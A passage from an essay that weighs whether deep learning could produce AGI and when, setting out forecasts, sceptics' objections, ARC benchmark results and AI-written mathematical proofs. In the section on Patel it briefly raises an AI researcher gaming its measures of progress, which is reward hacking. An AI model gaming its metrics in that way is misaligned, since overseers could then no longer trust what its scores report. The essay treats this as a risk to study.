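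Ngo, Chan and Mindermann also compare humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzees', yet humans are far more intelligent. Developers regularly make neural networks three times larger. If a threefold increase in brain size made such a difference in evolution, an AI that reached human level might soon surpass it.

The general argument that humans are not near an upper bound on intelligence is strong, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had stopped just where further improvement became impossible. The chimpanzee comparison is weaker, because human brains also differ in organisation, and people have language and culture to build on. Elephants have brains about three times as large as ours but are not more intelligent. Developers have also tripled the size of their networks many times, and the improvement was usually much smaller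 than the gap between a chimpanzee and a person. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann have become a little more cautious. In December 2022 they called it "very unlikely" that humans are "anywhere near" an upper bound, but they later wrote only that it seems "unlikely" that humans are near one.

### How the forecasts have aged

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, were among the furthest off, along with the general public. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders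 slightly overestimated it.

Longer forecasts still differ widely. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

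Todd's results give reason to suspect that the institute's dates are too late, especially as its panel answered in April and May, before the year's biggest results in mathematics. But they don't prove it, because underestimating revenue or a benchmark score over 18 months is a different mistake from misjudging how long the hardest remaining jobs will take.

The dates also refer to different achievements, most of them more demanding than the AGI in the premise:

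| Forecast | What AI must do | Median date | Compared with the paper's AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys published in 2018 and 2022 | Outperform humans at all tasks | 2061 and 2059 | Stricter, because the paper requires only a wide range of cognitive tasks |
| Grace and colleagues, 2024 | Outperform humans at every task | 2047 | Stricter, for the same reason |
| Cotra, 2020 | Change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 2050 | Different, because it concerns effects, not breadth of ability |
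| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 and 2047 | Stricter, because one stubborn occupation is enough to delay it |
| Erdil, 2026 | Automate work fully | 2040 | Stricter, especially if it includes physical work |

An AI that could match people at programming, scientific theory and management but failed at some other task might count as AGI under the paper's definition long before it passed any of the "all tasks" tests. Anyone who accepts one of those dates should therefore expect the paper's AGI by the same year at the latest, and probably earlier. Even the latest median in the table, 2061, is 35 years away, so these forecasts support "decades". The case for "years" depends more on the speed of recent progress and on giving significant weight to the early end of the forecasts.

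## The case against the premise, and the replies

### Whether deep learning is enough

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his part in developing deep learning, but he thinks large language models are a dead end. As Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he left Meta to build "world models" at his start-up, AMI. These systems learn how the physical world behaves and predict the results of actions.

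He has not changed his mind. In an October 2026 speech in Seoul, covered by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) in *The next generation of AI must understand the real world* (2026), he granted that predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics. But he said most information about the real world is much harder to predict than language. A teenager learns to drive in a few hours, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

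In November LeCun added a calculation, which IT之家 reported in *Training on text alone will never bring AI to human-level intelligence* (2026). A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (roughly, words), nearly all the text publicly available online. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, or about 115 terabytes in that time. LeCun rounds both totals to 100 and concludes that text alone can never be enough for human-level AI.

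LeCun's sums are right, but they measure raw data rather than how much a learner can get out of it. One moment of vision is nearly the same as the next, and people born blind can grow up with normal intelligence. His conclusion also concerns text, whereas Ngo, Chan and Mindermann allow for pretraining on other kinds of data and exclude physical skills like driving from their definition of AGI. The world models LeCun wants to build are themselves neural networks, and Ngo, Chan and Mindermann expect a similar analysis to apply to systems that plan with a learned model. He could be right about language models without refuting the claim that deep learning could produce AGI.

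If LeCun is right about language models, a robot controlled by one should stay unreliable at chores in an unfamiliar kitchen, however good the model is at mathematics. In the debate that Dwarkesh Patel published, Ege Erdil predicted that by 2027 AI would control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Such robots would count against LeCun's view only if a language model controlled them.

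Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks AGI will need neural networks combined with symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit symbols by rules, as in algebra. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus reject the view that "scaling is all you need" and point to large networks' persistent problems with reliable symbolic reasoning. Marcus predicted in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024) that generative AI would "soon flame out". It didn't, but he now argues that the newest models support his view of what AGI needs. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved unfamiliar puzzle games by writing a compact symbolic description of each one.

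Some experimental evidence supports combining neural networks with a search for explicit rules. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes a program with no neural network that searches for short rules to explain visual puzzles. It scored 13.33% on the public part of the test ARC-AGI-2. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, better than either alone. Large commercial models do far better. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes a score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. But OpenAI has disclosed little about how its Astra models work, so we can't tell how much of that success comes from the network alone.

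One could object that a network that uses search, tools and proof checkers may no longer count as deep learning. Ngo and colleagues leave combinations with other paradigms to future work, but whether their argument applies depends on which part of the system chooses the actions. If a trained network decides when to run a proof checker and what to do with the answer, training still shapes those choices through reward, so the arguments about reward hacking and unintended goals still apply. They would apply much less if programmers wrote the goals and the planner by hand and used a network only to recognise objects.

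Astra's symbolic descriptions look more like the first case, because the model wrote them itself. Marcus could therefore be right that AGI needs symbols while Ngo and colleagues are right that deep learning can produce it. They would disagree about whether a network can learn to use symbols reliably in open-ended work or programmers have to build that ability in. To find out, researchers would need to test models whose developers have disclosed the design.

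In a survey for the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This is weaker evidence against the claim that deep learning could produce AGI than it looks, because Ngo and colleagues assume better architectures and training tasks as well as greater scale. Someone who expects AGI from a new type of neural network could also have answered "unlikely".

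### The intractability argument

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the more ambitious objection that no practical method could learn human-like cognition from data, whatever the architecture.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine a developer who can draw as many examples as needed of situations paired with human behaviour. The developer must find a program, below some maximum length, that behaves as a person might in a new situation slightly more often than a program that picks behaviours at random. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that a method that could always find such a program in a reasonable time could also solve problems known as NP-hard. Most experts believe that the time needed to solve these grows too fast with the size of the problem for any method to be efficient.

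Michael Guerzhoy (2024) replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that van Rooij and colleagues' proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that learning is hard if the examples can follow any pattern, including patterns designed to defeat the learner. Human behaviour is a particular pattern with a lot of structure, and learning systems have built-in tendencies that may suit it. To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

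That reply seems to rule out the theorem as a limit on real systems. Language models already predict human writing far better than chance. The premise also requires human-level performance, not human-like thinking, and chess programs beat people without playing like them. The underlying worry could still be right. If it is, the computation needed should rise explosively as tasks become more varied and complex, which need not happen if Guerzhoy is right.

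### Whether high scores show general ability

François Chollet's objection concerns the capability claim. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is not intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. By that standard, a program that needs millions of games to master chess may be less intelligent than a child who learns the game in an afternoon.

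Chollet designed the ARC tests to measure this. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the aim. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 with the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. Scores then rose very quickly:

| Model | Date of report | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
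|---|---|---|---|
| Best models at launch | March 2026 | Under 1% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | – |

The September figures come from an ARC Prize post that Marcus reproduces. Mowshowitz reports the later figures, including Claude's in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra surpassed human performance on 96% of the levels.

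These results show that today's methods can cope with unfamiliar games to some extent. How strongly they support general intelligence depends partly on how we interpret the 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores. If one adapted setup works for every kind of task, using it is no more suspicious than giving a person a keyboard, but if engineers have to build a new one for each kind, some of the adaptability comes from the engineers.

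The scores also don't show whether models became better at learning or developers trained them on similar games. The next test, ARC-AGI-4, could help show which. Case and Danger describe it as a test of open-ended innovation. Models started close to zero on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI's o3 scored only 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, according to *ARC-AGI-2* by Chollet and colleagues. If the gains came mainly from training on similar tasks, existing models should start near zero again on ARC-AGI-4. If general ability has grown, they should start much higher.

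### What the mathematical proofs show

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open for 167 years. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

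Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). Whether VP equals VNP is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers, has no efficient formula of the kind that exists for the similar-looking determinant.

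In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus called the Riemann result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it was a sign of AGI. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and they had relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Medicine and business have no comparable resource. Marcus compared the result to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which generalised to little beyond chess.

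The point about guidance doesn't apply to all the results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Marcus had complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that OpenAI disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate, so nobody could tell whether the system was a step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean "with no generality whatsoever".

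Aaronson criticises sceptics who keep demanding harder tests. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved major mathematical problems. This is a fair criticism of anyone who chose that test and now dismisses it. But passing a test can also show that it measured less than people thought, as happened with chess, and Marcus's argument about checkable domains has to be judged on the evidence.

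The proofs leave out much of mathematics, which is part of that evidence. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston's view that mathematics produces understanding, not theorems by themselves. For example, Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, independently checked the code for the Riemann proof and found no errors. But Rubinstein's 265-page draft explanation, written with the help of three AI systems, reduced the argument to thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove in ordinary mathematical terms. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) also reports that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

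TASTE, a test by Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), measures judgment about research more directly. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the better one. On 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

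With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The labels also reflect experts' opinions about which proposal is better rather than which one worked. Still, the contrast with mathematics is striking, and models with human-level judgment about research should do better than this.

The paper's AGI must be able to formulate scientific theories and run a company, so the gap between models' performance on checkable and uncheckable work matters more than whether they prove another theorem. Marcus should expect the gap to persist as models improve. Someone who thinks the mathematical ability is general should expect the gap to narrow, with models choosing research projects that turn out well even when nobody could score the choice at the time.

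### Whether it will happen within decades

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them.

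Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about AI's effects, while the premise is about its ability. An AI that could run a company would be AGI even if no company used it. But slow adoption would delay the scenario in which people gradually hand control to AI. It could also delay AGI if models can learn some jobs only by doing them. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would look weaker if AI became good at managing hospitals or companies before many of them had adopted it.

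AI companies themselves have adopted AI quickly. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led over 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. He also cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, that Anthropic was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of its use of AI.

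Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, used to be a prominent doubter. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he argued that models lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving on the job. Employees become useful by building up context and learning from their mistakes over months, but a model loses most of what it has learned when a session ends. Early in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. That November he said he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

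Patel still doesn't think models can learn on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he calls GPT-6 "narrow intelligence", worse than people at almost everything, and notes that it can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. But he has changed his mind about how someone would fix this. Mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs, but AI developers mainly want methods that measurably improve their models, and persistent trial and error can find those. Patel therefore expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years. It would then make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and general learning ability would follow.

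One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part is defining measures of progress that a system can't game. Patel answered that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters a new video game. That is a reasonable answer for parts of AI research, but Wu's worry is the same reward-hacking problem Ngo and colleagues describe. An automated researcher could raise the scores without producing the ability they are supposed to measure.

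Erdil has changed his forecast too, though by less. In a 2025 podcast episode called *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which depended on changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower. The title implied a date in the mid-2050s, well after his current median of 2040. In the November debate, Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while Erdil put it at 20%. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, when Erdil expected AI that could beat any video game sold on Steam.

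If AI does most AI research by 2028 but models still can't learn an ordinary office job from a few months' experience, Patel's original doubt will have proved more accurate than his new forecast.

### Whether "AGI" is too vague to forecast

People already dispute whether particular models are AGI. In September, Marcus disputed claims by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, and two months later Patel called GPT-6 narrow. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no threshold of capability would trigger sudden effects on the world, so we would learn little from an announcement that someone had reached AGI.

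One reply is to make the definition measurable. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, scored models in ten areas of human cognition against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, with almost nothing for storing long-term memories, the weakness that worried Patel. But weighting the ten areas equally is a choice, and a system that scored 90% could still be useless for jobs that depend on the missing 10%.

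Another reply is that a vague threshold matters little if AI would cross its loose and strict versions within a few years of each other. The 69-year gap between two similar milestones in the survey by Grace and colleagues casts doubt on this. The objection is therefore serious for anyone who gives a date. It is much weaker against the claim that deep learning could produce AI that outperforms people at running companies and developing scientific theories, because people can judge those abilities without agreeing on what to call them.
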